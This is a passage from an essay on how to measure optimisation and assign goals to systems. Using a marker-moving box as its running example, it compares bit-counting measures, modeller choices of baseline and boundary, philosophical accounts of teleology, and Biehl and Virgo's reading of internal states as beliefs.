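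Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the essay also presents, gives up convex-linearity. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would have produced at least as much expected utility, so an action that changes a great deal but barely raises expected utility gets a low score. Disturbance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes from the baseline with a code designed for the new distribution. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. Raising the chance of the good one to 75 per cent scores about 0.21 bits, and raising it to 99 per cent scores about 2.3. Making it certain scores infinitely many bits, because the new code has no way to describe the bad outcome. A box that always brings the marker to cell 6 would also get an infinite score if only that cell had any value. An infinite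 score for any system that is certain to reach its single best outcome seems weird, although MacDermott and Oldenziel find the proposal interesting and "not obviously weird".

None of the six conditions covers several tasks together. When two events are independent, their Shannon information adds, and MacDermott and Oldenziel think something similar should hold for optimisation, though they don't work out how. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't always add in this way. Suppose two boxes on separate rows both bring their markers to cell 6, and higher numbers are better. Each scores 1.4 bits, about 2.8 in total. But if the modeller ranks the pair by the sum of the two cell numbers, 15 of the 64 possible pairs do at least as well, and the joint score is only about 2.1 bits. Under this ranking, one box can make up for the other's poor result, so there are more ways to do well.

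### Utilities as code lengths

John Wentworth proposed a different link between utilities and bits in 2021. He turned the utility function into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* writes it in base 2:

q(x) = 2<sup>u(x)</sup> ÷ Z, where Z is the sum of 2<sup>u(y)</sup> over all outcomes y

An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, using −log₂ q(x) bits for an outcome of probability q(x). Substituting the formula for q gives a length of log₂ Z − u(x). Since Z is the same for every outcome, one extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. If the outcome is uncertain, the average length is log₂ Z minus the expected utility, so an action that maximises expected utility also minimises the average description length in this code.

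Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Raising two to each utility gives 1, 2 and 4, so the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the code lengths are about 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 2 bits. Now double the utilities to 0, 2 and 4. The probabilities become 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, and the same move saves 4 bits. In both cases, the number of bits saved equals the utility gained. Doubling the utilities doesn't change which gambles are better, and the system need not have done anything differently. MacDermott and Oldenziel therefore accept the equivalence but deny that it provides a useful measure of optimisation.

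A reader suggested that the unit might mean something after all, because real systems don't always pick the best option and may just choose better options more often than worse ones. If a system chose each outcome with the probabilities above, doubling the utilities would raise its chance of choosing the best from 57 to 76 per cent, which an observer could detect. This suggestion depends on an assumption about how the system chooses, and another participant asked where the scale would come from.

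A perfect maximiser always reaches the best outcome, so it does not reproduce the distribution q. With utilities 0, 1 and 2, encoding outcomes with a code optimised for q would take about 1.38 bits on average for a system that matched q, and 0.81 bits for a perfect maximiser. The distribution represents how good each outcome is, and need not match how often each one happens.

### Set, ordering and distribution

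| Description of the target | What it can express | What it leaves out | What the modeller must supply to count bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | Whether the system succeeded | Partial progress, and goals with no finishing point | The set and a baseline |
| Ordering | Which of two outcomes is better, including for goals with no finishing point | How much better, so it cannot settle many choices between gambles | The ordering and a baseline |
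| Distribution built from utilities | How much better one outcome is than another, so it can settle choices between gambles | Goals for which the sum Z is infinite | A utility for each outcome, including the unit |

The last limitation affects the worker who always wants more money. If each extra pound adds one unit of utility and there is no upper limit, the sum of the powers of two is infinite, so no such distribution exists, although the bank balances can still be ordered.

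A modeller can easily turn utilities into an ordering, and an ordering into a set by choosing a cut-off. Reversing either step requires information that the simpler description does not contain. For example, a modeller might try to turn the target set "cell 6" into a distribution by giving cell 6 a probability of 1. Every other cell would then have a probability of 0 and an infinitely long description. A box that reached cell 6 99 per cent of the time would have an infinite average description length, just like one that reached it 1 per cent of the time, although the first is plainly better. Giving cell 6 a utility of 1 and the other cells 0 avoids this problem, but the modeller has to choose those numbers.

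The bits in the three descriptions also sometimes measure different things. With these utilities, moving the marker from any other cell to cell 6 saves exactly one bit of description, whether the row has eight cells or eight thousand. Under an even baseline, Yudkowsky's measure gives the box 3 bits for reaching cell 6 on the short row and about 13 on the long one.

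## What the modeller contributes to the target

The box scored ten more bits on the longer row only because the modeller counted more places where the marker could have stopped. Besides the ranking, the modeller supplies four things that affect the score: the variables that make up a state, the coarse-graining, the baseline, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings. *Coarse-graining* means grouping detailed states together and ignoring the differences within each group. Changing any of the four can change the verdict on the box, even if the marker moves the same way.

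### Variables and coarse-graining

Suppose the box also contains k switches and turns them all off by the end of every run. A modeller who includes the switches has 8 × 2<sup>k</sup> states instead of eight. If the baseline makes all of them equally likely, and the ranking puts "marker at cell 6, every switch off" alone at the top, the score rises from 3 bits to 3 + k, or 23 bits with twenty switches. A reader of Flint's essay used dummy dimensions like these to argue that any system can be made to look like an arbitrarily powerful optimiser. The same reader mentioned a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. It scores 8 bits with an 8-bit variable and 64 bits with a 64-bit variable, though the second task is no harder.

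The modeller could rank states by the marker's position alone, so that all switch settings tie and the score stays at 3 bits. But this assumes that the switches are irrelevant to the box's target, which is part of what the modeller wanted to find out. If a machine were built to clear memory, turning off the same switches should count towards its score. The reader suggested using Occam's razor to select the simplest adequate state space, but suspected that the result would still depend on the modeller's prior assumptions.

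Two modellers who record the same information can still disagree. Suppose the row is continuous and eight units long, so cell 6 runs from 5 to 6. One modeller records the marker's distance from the left end, and the other records the square of that distance. Each assumes all values of the recorded quantity are equally likely. The first gives cell 6 a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits. The second gives it (36 − 25)/64, or about 2.5 bits.

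Coarse-graining can also create the appearance of a target. Imagine clockwork that shifts the marker four cells to the right, or fewer if it reaches the end of the row. From cells 1, 2 and 3 the marker goes to 5, 6 and 7, and from anywhere else it goes to 8. A modeller who records cells sees that the final position partly depends on the start. A modeller who records only the left and right halves sees every run end in the right half, as if the clockwork were steering there. A finer grouping can increase the number of bits measured. If each cell contains ten narrow strips and a box always leaves the marker in the same strip, an even baseline gives about 6.3 bits instead of 3.

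### Baselines

The choice of baseline can matter even more. In the original run, the marker starts at cell 2 and is at cell 6 after five ticks. If cell 6 alone is at the top of the ranking, the run scores 3 bits against an even baseline. Another reasonable baseline is a box that moves the marker left, moves it right or leaves it alone with equal probability at each tick. To reach cell 6 in five ticks, this box has to move the marker right four times and leave it alone once. It can do this in five ways out of 243, so the run scores about 5.6 bits. If the modeller instead uses the row without a box as the baseline, the marker stays at cell 2, so the chance of finding it at cell 6 is zero and the score is infinite.

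Readers discussing *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised several cases of this kind. One imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics continue to hold in the first, and each of a vast number of others breaks them in a different way. If every outcome counts equally, anything that leaves the laws of physics intact looks like a superb optimiser. The reader concluded that every measure needs a baseline, and that a measure that seems to lack one uses one implicitly.

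Another reader pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A good baseline would make tacos less likely in the desert. But choosing those probabilities requires knowing what makes a task difficult, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. This reader considers finding the right default distribution to be basically "the entire problem".

People also adjust the baseline to their own abilities. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that a solution may seem unimpressive to a human because it is obvious, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would struggle to find it. The human is comparing it with what a person could do without effort, rather than with random noise. This baseline is sensible for judging a colleague, but a snail judged by it would appear to be bad at everything.

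### Boundaries and the disorder outside them

Suppose the box records the marker's starting cell in a log that was blank before the run. A modeller who tracks only the marker sees eight possible starting states lead to one final state. If the modeller includes the log, eight possible starting states, each with a blank log, lead to eight possible final states, each with the marker at cell 6 and a different log entry. The number of possible states stays the same, and the three bits of information about the starting cell have moved from the marker to the log.

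Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, makes this point with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that lets gas molecules pass from the right chamber of a box to the left but not back. All the gas ends up on the left, whatever its initial arrangement. An observer who leaves the demon out of the system can describe the gas as wanting to shrink, which Samengo considers a rather accurate description of its behaviour. But the demon has to remember where the molecules came from. If the observer includes that memory in the system, the total entropy stays the same and the goal disappears.

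Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw boundaries. People say that a plant grows because they count what comes up in spring as the plant, and not the dirt it leaves on the ground in autumn. Observers do choose the boundary, but Samengo overstates their role. An observer can decide to look only at the gas, but not whether the gas collects on one side. In Samengo's own example, describing the gas as wanting to shrink starts to produce bad predictions if the demon stops working at weekends.

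The laws of physics also limit what can happen across the boundary. Daniel C explains in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that an agent can reduce the entropy of something else in three ways, by releasing waste heat into the surroundings, storing the disorder in its memory, or using information it already has. As an example of the third, suppose somebody gives the box a correct note of the marker's starting cell. The marker and the note together have eight possible states before the run, because the note always matches the marker. They also have eight afterwards, with the marker at cell 6 and the note unchanged. The box can therefore remove all the uncertainty about the marker without adding entropy anywhere.

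A mushroom growing in a sealed chamber is a physical example of the same accounting. As the fungus grows, it breaks down organic matter in the soil and gives off heat, carbon dioxide and water. Vastly more arrangements of the chamber's atoms fit a mushroom, spent soil and warmer air than fit spores and fresh soil, so total entropy has risen. The target looks narrow only because the modeller tracks the shape of the mushroom and ignores the exact motions of the gas and the soil.

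Yudkowsky's world-saving switch works in the same way, with the disorder going into a photon that nobody cares about. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that if people's preferences did not separate the variables they care about from everything else, the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimisation, since there would be nowhere to put the disorder. The modeller of the mushroom has to make a similar separation, though the fungus has no known preferences about which variables matter.

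The boundary also determines what counts as a disturbance. Another reader of Flint's essay considered a satellite with rockets that correct its orbit. If the modeller includes the rockets in the system, the target is the intended orbit and atmospheric drag is a disturbance. If the modeller includes the drag but leaves out the rockets, the target is wreckage on the ground and each orbital correction is a disturbance.

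### Frames for agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this kind of argument from scores to whether something is an agent at all. They take four properties of agency, mainly from earlier work in philosophy, and argue that an observer must make a separate choice to judge each one. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

- **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. In a learning program, the boundary might enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the program's best policy can differ depending on which.
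- **Source of action.** An agent originates its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball supplies the energy that knocks over a wall. Abel and colleagues rely here on a method by Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in causal models. Whether the method finds one depends on which variables the modeller put in the model.
- **Normativity.** An agent has goals or norms. But one can say that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. An observer needs some further principle to exclude goals like these.
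- **Adaptivity.** An agent changes what it does in response to what it observes. A policy that maps each observation to a fixed action does this in one sense, because different observations produce different actions. In another sense it never changes, because the same observation always produces the same action.

The first two choices correspond to the modeller's choices of boundary and variables. The choice about adaptivity resembles coarse-graining, because it determines which changes in behaviour count as differences.

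Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They make a good case that an observer has to choose a frame. They are less convincing when they call the choice arbitrary, because some possible frames can be better than others. For example, a frame in which a rock's goal is to convince everyone it is a rock doesn't help predict where the rock will roll. Abel and colleagues suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain, and list this as a question for future research. If that succeeds, agency could depend on the frame even though some frames are better than others for reasons other than taste.

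### Would an all-knowing observer see any optimisation?

A more radical argument says that optimisation exists only for observers who don't know enough. Garrett Baker raised it in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. How much a system optimises depends on how surprising its outcome is.
2. How surprising an outcome is depends on what the observer knows.
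3. An observer who knew everything would have foreseen the actual outcome with certainty.
4. An outcome that is certain carries −log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
5. Therefore nothing optimises for an observer who knows everything.

Baker also gave a more everyday version of the argument. If the measure depends on surprise, a program would no longer count as an optimisation algorithm for the person who wrote it and knows where it will end up. That is plainly wrong, and Baker took it as a reason to distrust the measure.

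Samengo reaches a similar conclusion from physics. If an observer specifies the state of every particle in the universe, the entropy of that description is zero. The laws of physics are reversible, so the entropy stays at zero. Goal-directed behaviour, which Samengo identifies with falling entropy, therefore appears only when the observer describes the system in less detail or looks at only part of it.

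Altair replied to Baker that Yudkowsky's measure uses the probability of doing as well if no optimiser were present. An observer can calculate this without believing that there is no optimiser, so the measure doesn't depend on the observer's own surprise. Someone who knows that the box is steering the marker will not be surprised to find it at cell 6, but can still work out how unlikely that would be otherwise. Baker remained uneasy, and compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that the bits measure the amount of optimisation, as length measures an object, but don't define it. By his definition, a system optimises when its state moves up an ordering.

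Another participant illustrated Altair's reply with a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the builder thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. More knowledge could make the builder even more confident that the room would have stayed untidy, which would raise the score and make the robot look like a stronger optimiser.

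This refutes Baker's conclusion but creates a different problem for the measure. In a deterministic world, an all-knowing observer would know exactly what the room would be like without the robot. If it would be untidy, the tidy room scores infinitely many bits, and if it would be tidy anyway, the score is zero. Such an observer could say whether the robot made a difference but could not get a score like 11 bits. Intermediate scores come from details that a less knowledgeable observer leaves out. The participant with the robot suggested avoiding imaginary worlds by running a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot. But if the experimenter found one tidy room among 2,048, the rooms would have differed in some way the experimenter had not controlled.

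### Removing the optimiser

The modeller also has to decide what "without the robot" means. To find this baseline, the modeller draws a circle around the optimiser and deletes it. Abram Demski, in an exchange with Altair about optimisation and agency, doubted that this step could have a satisfying mathematical definition. He thought it was clear how to do this in many cases but not in general, and suspected that any algorithm for it would need an "agency detector". If so, deletion would be a poor starting point for defining agents.

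Altair didn't find the deletion strange. A hiker who climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of suburban houses realises at once that some optimisation process has been at work. Someone who admires a friend's competence can compare the friend with a typical person in the same situation. Removing the box is less straightforward, because it could mean lifting the box off the row, switching it off or making it move at random, and these may give different baselines.

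Altair's alternative comes from dynamical systems theory. The modeller considers every possible trajectory of the whole system, measures how far each one climbs the ranking, and compares the observed trajectory with the average, without deleting anything. An optimising trajectory contributes to the average too, but has little effect if most trajectories don't climb nearly as far. Altair attributed this idea to Flint. Demski pointed out that Flint looks for basins of attraction and makes no such comparison, but agreed that Flint's approach also avoids removing the agent.

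This baseline handles the universe well, because nearly every trajectory leads towards maximum entropy and one that does is not unusual. But whether the box counts as an optimiser depends on which trajectories the modeller treats as possible. If the modeller varies only the marker's starting cell and the box works from all eight, every trajectory ends at cell 6. The observed run is then exactly average, and the box doesn't count as an optimiser. To get a different result, the modeller has to include states in which the parts of the box are arranged differently, since most of those arrangements would not steer the marker anywhere. Altair accepts that the average requires a measure over trajectories, which sets how much each one counts. The dynamics determine where each starting state leads, but not how much weight to give it.

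Demski prefers to define agency relative to an observer. He thinks people perceive agency in something when it is better at some task than they are. Altair objected that children are clearly agents even though he is better than they are at everything. Demski replied that children often surprise him in pursuit of their own goals. In harder cases, he would consider the child from the perspective of observers with less time, memory and data. An all-knowing observer could find agents the same way, by asking which things a more limited observer would predict best by trusting them to reach their goals.

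### Real patterns

Dennett would deny that an all-knowing observer has any reason to ignore goals. In *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

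*Measuring Optimization Power* takes a view closer to the Martians'. Yudkowsky writes that a powerful enough mind might not need to treat humans as having goals, because it could model the regularities of their brains like moving parts in a machine. He and Dennett can both be right, because Yudkowsky is asking what a mind needs in order to predict and Dennett is asking what is there to be noticed. An observer who knew everything about the box would know that the marker went from cell 2 to cell 6, and that it would also have gone there from cell 8. The second fact remains true even when the first is no longer surprising. The argument from complete knowledge seems persuasive mainly because it considers a single history and leaves out what the system would have done in others.

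Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, with alternating blocks of black and white and some dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If each dot has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, describing the errors takes about 73 bits, and describing the blocks takes a few more. At 25 per cent the errors alone take about 730 bits, and at 50 per cent nothing is saved. Dennett allows that two observers may see different patterns in the same data, one simpler but with more errors, without either being mistaken. The modeller's choice of coarse-graining may likewise be a choice between real patterns.

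### Does description length make the target objective?

Description length might provide the neutral measure that probabilities didn't, if it doesn't depend on the observer. Altair suggested something like this in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. An ice cube has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, which he regards as a fact about the water and not about anyone's knowledge. He proposed that a system is being objectively optimised if the complexity of its state is falling, though he was still working out the mathematics. The proposal fits a machine that blanks a disk full of random data, but not one that reliably copies a long random password onto a blank disk, because the disk's complexity rises even though the machine hits a very narrow target.

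Daniel C uses complexity for a more limited purpose, to measure how much disorder the demon's memory can still absorb. If entropy depends on an observer's probabilities, changing the observer's beliefs seems to change how much work the demon can do, which is absurd. Using the complexity of the memory's contents avoids this, because the demon can compress contents that follow a pattern and free some space, whatever anyone else believes. But the modeller must still choose a coarse-graining, a way to write each coarse-grained state as a string of bits, and a universal computer to measure the string's complexity.

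A standard result, the invariance theorem, limits how much the choice of computer or language can matter. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K<sub>A</sub>(x) − K<sub>B</sub>(x)| ≤ c

where K<sub>A</sub>(x) is the length of the shortest description of x in language A. The reason is that anyone can turn a description in B into one in A by adding a program that translates B into A. The constant needs to be no larger than the longer of the two translation programs, and it doesn't depend on x. Daniel C reports an argument that the effect is small for any realistic pair of computers, so that people can treat the complexity of a state as objective.

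That may be reasonable for a gas, where the entropy is enormous, but not for the box. Naming one of eight cells takes three bits, and a translation program could easily take hundreds. Two modellers might therefore disagree about whether "it moves the marker to cell 6" is a shorter description than "it leaves the marker on a random cell", and each could be right in their own language. Suppose one modeller's language makes the goal description 300 bits longer than the random one, and that modeller halves a description's starting weight for each extra bit. Each run that ends at cell 6 favours the goal by three bits, because the random description gave that result a probability of 1/8. The modeller would need a hundred such runs before the two descriptions had equal weight. Someone with a more convenient language might favour the goal before the first run.

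Using description length does not remove the problem of dummy switches either. A random setting of k switches usually takes about k bits to describe, while "all off" takes very few once k is known. Turning them all off therefore lowers the complexity of the state by nearly k bits, so the modeller still has to decide whether the switches belong in the state.

The constant difference in description length between modellers' languages matters much less for a system such as AlphaGo's policy network, whose mechanical description contains millions of numbers. If the goal description is millions of bits shorter than the mechanical one, two modellers whose languages differ by a few hundred bits will still agree that it is shorter.

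## What the agent contributes to the target

Modellers may agree that a system can be described more briefly by giving it a goal, but still state that goal in terms the system doesn't use. On a rival view, the terms should come from the system itself, so the target depends on how the agent divides up outcomes, what it believes possible and which outcomes it prefers. The philosopher Matthew Tugby holds part of this view in *Teleology* (2024), where he requires judgements about a system's goals to rest on the nature of that system.

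The two views differ on the target of the faulty box, which stores a 7 but stops the marker at cell 6 because its sensor reads one cell too high. An observer who judges by where the marker stops will name cell 6 as the target. On the rival view, the target is cell 7, and the box misses it because its sensor gives the wrong position for the marker.

This claim has content only if "divides up", "believes" and "prefers" refer to something physical. To divide up outcomes, the box needs internal states that change with some differences outside it but not others, and these changes must affect what it does. If the sensor gives one voltage for cells 1 to 4 and another for cells 5 to 8, the box has two categories, however many cells the modeller counts. To have a preference, the box needs a part that compares results and makes the box act on the comparison. The stored 7 plays this role, since replacing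 it with a 4 would make the marker stop at cell 3.

A belief would be an internal state that represents conditions outside the box, changes as signals arrive and influences what the box does next. It must also be able to be false, and that ability is harder to identify in a voltage. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe teleosemantics, an approach that explains meaning through biological norms that make error possible. Most of its supporters derive these norms from natural selection, while Barandiaran and Rama derive them from the way an organism maintains itself. The box did not evolve and does not maintain itself, so its norms would presumably have to come from the engineer.

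Philosophers of biology had a version of this dispute in the 1970s, which Okasha (2022) reviews in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Andrew Woodfield held that having a goal basically means wanting something, and that people extend the idea to any process produced by an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Ernest Nagel replied that nothing inside a tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog. He also rejected the view that an internal program makes a process goal-directed, because people can reliably judge goals without observing the program. Okasha thinks Nagel is right about the tadpole but finds the second objection weak, because Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is.

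### A mouse that isn't there

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goals without mentioning minds. Tugby (2024) summarises their theory in *The property of goal-directedness*. Much like Flint's definition, the theory identifies a goal as an outcome that a system reaches from different starting points and despite disturbances. Israel Scheffler published objections to the theory in 1959 and 1963. In one of his examples, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out.

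Suppose a cat is waiting by a wall with no mouse behind it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) described a goal as a relation in time or space to another object or event, but here there is no mouse for the cat to be related to. The actual end state doesn't define the goal either, since the cat will eventually walk away hungry. In Flint's terms, the room as it is lies outside the basin of attraction for "the cat has caught a mouse". A mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese poses a similar problem for measures based on behaviour.

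The crouching also fits many goals. Scheffler asked what grounds anyone could have for saying that the cat is after a mouse and not, say, a bird. The obvious answer is that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared. Tugby thinks this kind of account, based on what the system would do, gives the theory its best chance, but he collects counterexamples to it. Suppose the cat's owner would put down salmon at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, even though it has been waiting for one.

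Adding a condition that the cat's state of mind stays the same when the mouse appears deals with the salmon but not with every other case. Tugby mentions a bird of prey that systematically misses its mark and wounds animals instead of killing them. If it would do this in any surroundings, everything it does or would do suggests that it aims to wound. Excluding "obstacles" doesn't work well either. Nobody could list them all, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the condition is only that the outcome would happen unless something stopped it.

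The account also attributes goals that the cat doesn't have. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it is not crouching there for cream. The difference seems to lie in why the cat chose this spot. It expects a mouse to come out of the hole but has no such expectation about cream, and it can expect a mouse even if the hole is empty. Franz Brentano, whom Roderick Chisholm quotes in *Intentional Inexistence*, thought that all mental phenomena are directed in this way at an object that need not be real.

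Tugby is more attracted to the idea that goal-directedness is a basic property of some systems, one that explains what they would do rather than consisting in it. He considers inner representations only briefly, because he finds it difficult to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have them. That is a good objection to a theory meant to cover thermostats as well as cats, but a much weaker objection to the claim that this cat's target depends on what the cat expects.

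### A player with a hidden substitute

Removing the optimiser to find a baseline causes a different problem when something else would have taken over its job. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, describes such a case in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He argues against the view that a system optimises for a goal if and only if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were randomly scrambled. Filan had already argued that some things, such as bottle caps, meet this condition without being optimisers. Here he looks for optimisers that don't meet it.

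He adapts a Frankfurt case, a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. A woman decides to shoot a man and does so. She does not know that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. She seems responsible for the killing, although she could not have avoided it.

In Filan's version, he is playing go, imagining what would follow from various moves and choosing those that make him more likely to win. He does not know that the go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and would take over and play better if Filan vanished or started playing very badly. Suppose Filan wins 70 per cent of such games and Shin would win 99 per cent. Removing Filan then lowers his side's chance of losing from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, so the definition implies that he is optimising to lose. If Yudkowsky's measure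 uses the same removal as its baseline, a win scores about 0.014 bits. If Shin left the room and random moves would win one game in 1,024, the same win would score 10 bits, even though Filan would think and play the same way.

Filan believes that Flint's definition handles the case well, at least if the opponent is weaker than he is. The definition does imply that the game tends towards a win from many positions. But the room with Shin in it has that tendency whether or not Filan is a good player. Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so it doesn't settle what Filan himself is trying to do.

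A reader of the essay doubted that the counterexample succeeds. The reader argued that if Filan only wanted his side to win, he would be failing to optimise for that goal unless he let Shin play. He may instead be optimising well for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun. The reader recognised that this reasoning could make anything a system does count as its goal, and so wanted modellers to attribute only simple goals, as in Kosoy's measure.

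This reply treats Filan as though he knew about Shin, and the reader conceded that Kosoy's measure has difficulty with agents who are mistaken. The reader gave the example of Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a single button. People outside have given her exhaustive evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings, which she likes, but it actually destroys them. A modeller who looks only at the results of her presses would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

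To avoid this conclusion, the modeller can average over all the worlds in which Alice might have received the same evidence. Suppose the button creates a painting in 99 of every 100 such worlds and destroys one in the remaining world. Pressing it then creates a net 0.98 paintings on average, which suits somebody who likes paintings. But the figure of 99 in 100 has to come from somebody's *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. If the modeller uses one prior for every agent, agents with different priors will look silly. To use Alice's own prior, the modeller has to extract it from her, along with the concepts she uses to think about the world. The reader considered extracting those concepts, a task known as ontology identification, the core problem.

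The reader's diagnosis seems right, and it applies to Filan and the cat as well as Alice. Each acts sensibly given what they believe, and a modeller who replaces those beliefs with the facts gets the target wrong.

### Search over represented options

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that runs an internal search guided by an objective it represents, which places the target inside the system. The box could meet this definition by simulating its options. With a sensor reading of 5 and a stored 7, it would predict a reading of 4 if it moved the marker left, 5 if it kept the marker still and 6 if it moved the marker right. It would then move the marker right, because 6 is closest to 7.

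Another box could make the same movements from all eight cells by using a table that lists an action for each reading: right for readings below 7, stay for 7 and left for readings above 7. Only the searching box is an optimiser in this sense. To change the target, you would change one stored number in the searching box but several entries in the table.

Evan Hubinger defended the definition in a 2021 interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. His main reason is that behaviour during training can't show whether a network pursues an objective or gets the same results by rules of thumb, or which objective it pursues. He imagines training a network on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the network might get lost, reach the exit or go to the arrow. Its behaviour in the small mazes doesn't show which it will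 do. Hubinger thinks this depends on which internal mechanisms training favours, and that researchers therefore need a definition that refers to mechanisms.

The maze example is a good argument against relying on behaviour in training, but not against using behaviour at all, because the larger maze does separate the exit-seeker from the arrow-seeker. The definition matters more for the two boxes, because no placement of the marker could distinguish them. Filan also suggested that training mostly selects networks for what they do, which would make behaviour the easier thing to predict. Hubinger agreed that training selects this way, but replied that this can't explain why it produces one network rather than another when both behave alike on every training example.

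Critics object that the definition excludes too much. Human beings pursue goals, yet presumably no part of the brain stores an objective function for the rest to maximise. A small feedforward network, which passes signals in one direction from input to output, also does no explicit search. When trained in a simple game with chests and keys, such a network can learn to go to the nearest key, as if it wanted keys. These exclusions are harmless if the definition is only meant to pick out one kind of mechanism, but it is too narrow as an account of where targets come from, because it implies that the person, the network and the box with the table have no target.

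### Internal states as beliefs

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a modeller can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs held by a rational agent. They don't require a search, but they do assume that the modeller knows exactly how those states change, which they admit is a strong assumption. Their test is whether the machine's physical workings fit the interpretation, whereas Dennett's was whether treating something as rational helps to predict it.

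The machine has an internal state m, receives an input i at each step, moves to a new state m′ and produces an output ω(m) that depends only on its state. The interpretation adds several things that need not physically exist:

- a set of hidden states h, the ways the world might be;
- a map ψ that turns each internal state into a belief, with ψ(h | m) the probability the belief gives to h;
- a model κ, which gives the probability of the next hidden state and the next input, given the present hidden state and the machine's action;
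- a reward for each combination of hidden state and action, which represents the goal.

The hidden states, model and rewards together form a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions by an agent that can't see the whole state of its world.

The first condition is that beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. When the machine goes from m to m′ on input i, the new belief must be

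ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ<sub>h</sub> κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(h | m) ÷ the same sum added up over every possible h′

The second condition is that the machine always produces the best output for its current belief:

ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))

Here π\* is an optimal policy, one that earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose a box that moves along a row has a sensor and a counter that starts at 0. At each tick the sensor sends either "left" or "right". The counter goes up by one for "right" and down by one for "left", and the box moves right if the counter is at 0 or above and left otherwise. A modeller might suppose that a lamp hangs permanently over one end of the row, that the sensor indicates the correct end three times in four, and that each move towards the lamp earns a reward of 1. On this interpretation, the counter represents the odds that the lamp is on the right,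 and each step up multiplies them by three. A count of 0 means a probability of 1/2, 1 means 3/4 and 2 means 9/10.

To check the first condition, take a count of 1 and the signal "right". The probability that the lamp is on the right and the sensor signals correctly is 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16. The probability that the lamp is on the left and the sensor signals incorrectly is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. The new belief that the lamp is on the right should therefore be 9/10, which is what a count of 2 represents. The signal "left" gives 3/16 for both possibilities, so the new belief should be 1/2, which matches the counter's return to 0. The same calculation works for every other count. The second condition also holds. The box's moves affect neither the lamp nor the sensor, so the best move is always towards the more likely end, and at a count of 0 the two ends are equally good.

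Now suppose the counter can't go above 2. When it is at 2, another "right" should raise the probability from 9/10 to 27/28, but the counter can't change, so this interpretation fails. Biehl and Virgo accept that their definition excludes approximate reasoners because it requires exact updating. This restriction is serious because every real counter has a largest value and people don't update exactly.

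Biehl and Virgo's worked example, a decision problem from Edward Sondik, shows what the second condition adds. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first of two hidden states, and it updates correctly. In their table of rewards, action 1 earns 4 in the first hidden state and action 2 earns nothing, yet the machine takes action 2 even when it gives that state a probability of 1. No later gain is large enough to make up for this. The machine's choices make sense if the numbers are costs, and the title of Sondik's 1978 paper mentions discounted costs, so Biehl and Virgo have probably mislabelled them. This would not affect the belief condition, which doesn't involve rewards.

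Beliefs can be consistent without being correct. If somebody removes the lamp and drives the sensor with coin tosses, the counter works as before and the interpretation still holds. Biehl and Virgo intend this, because they want to keep an agent's model of its environment separate from the environment. Their approach can therefore handle a missing mouse or Alice's lying informants. The map ψ can also coarse-grain internal states by assigning the same belief to several of them. If the box's casing warms up without changing the count, the modeller can treat the warm and cold states as one.

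### Carrying a goal between models

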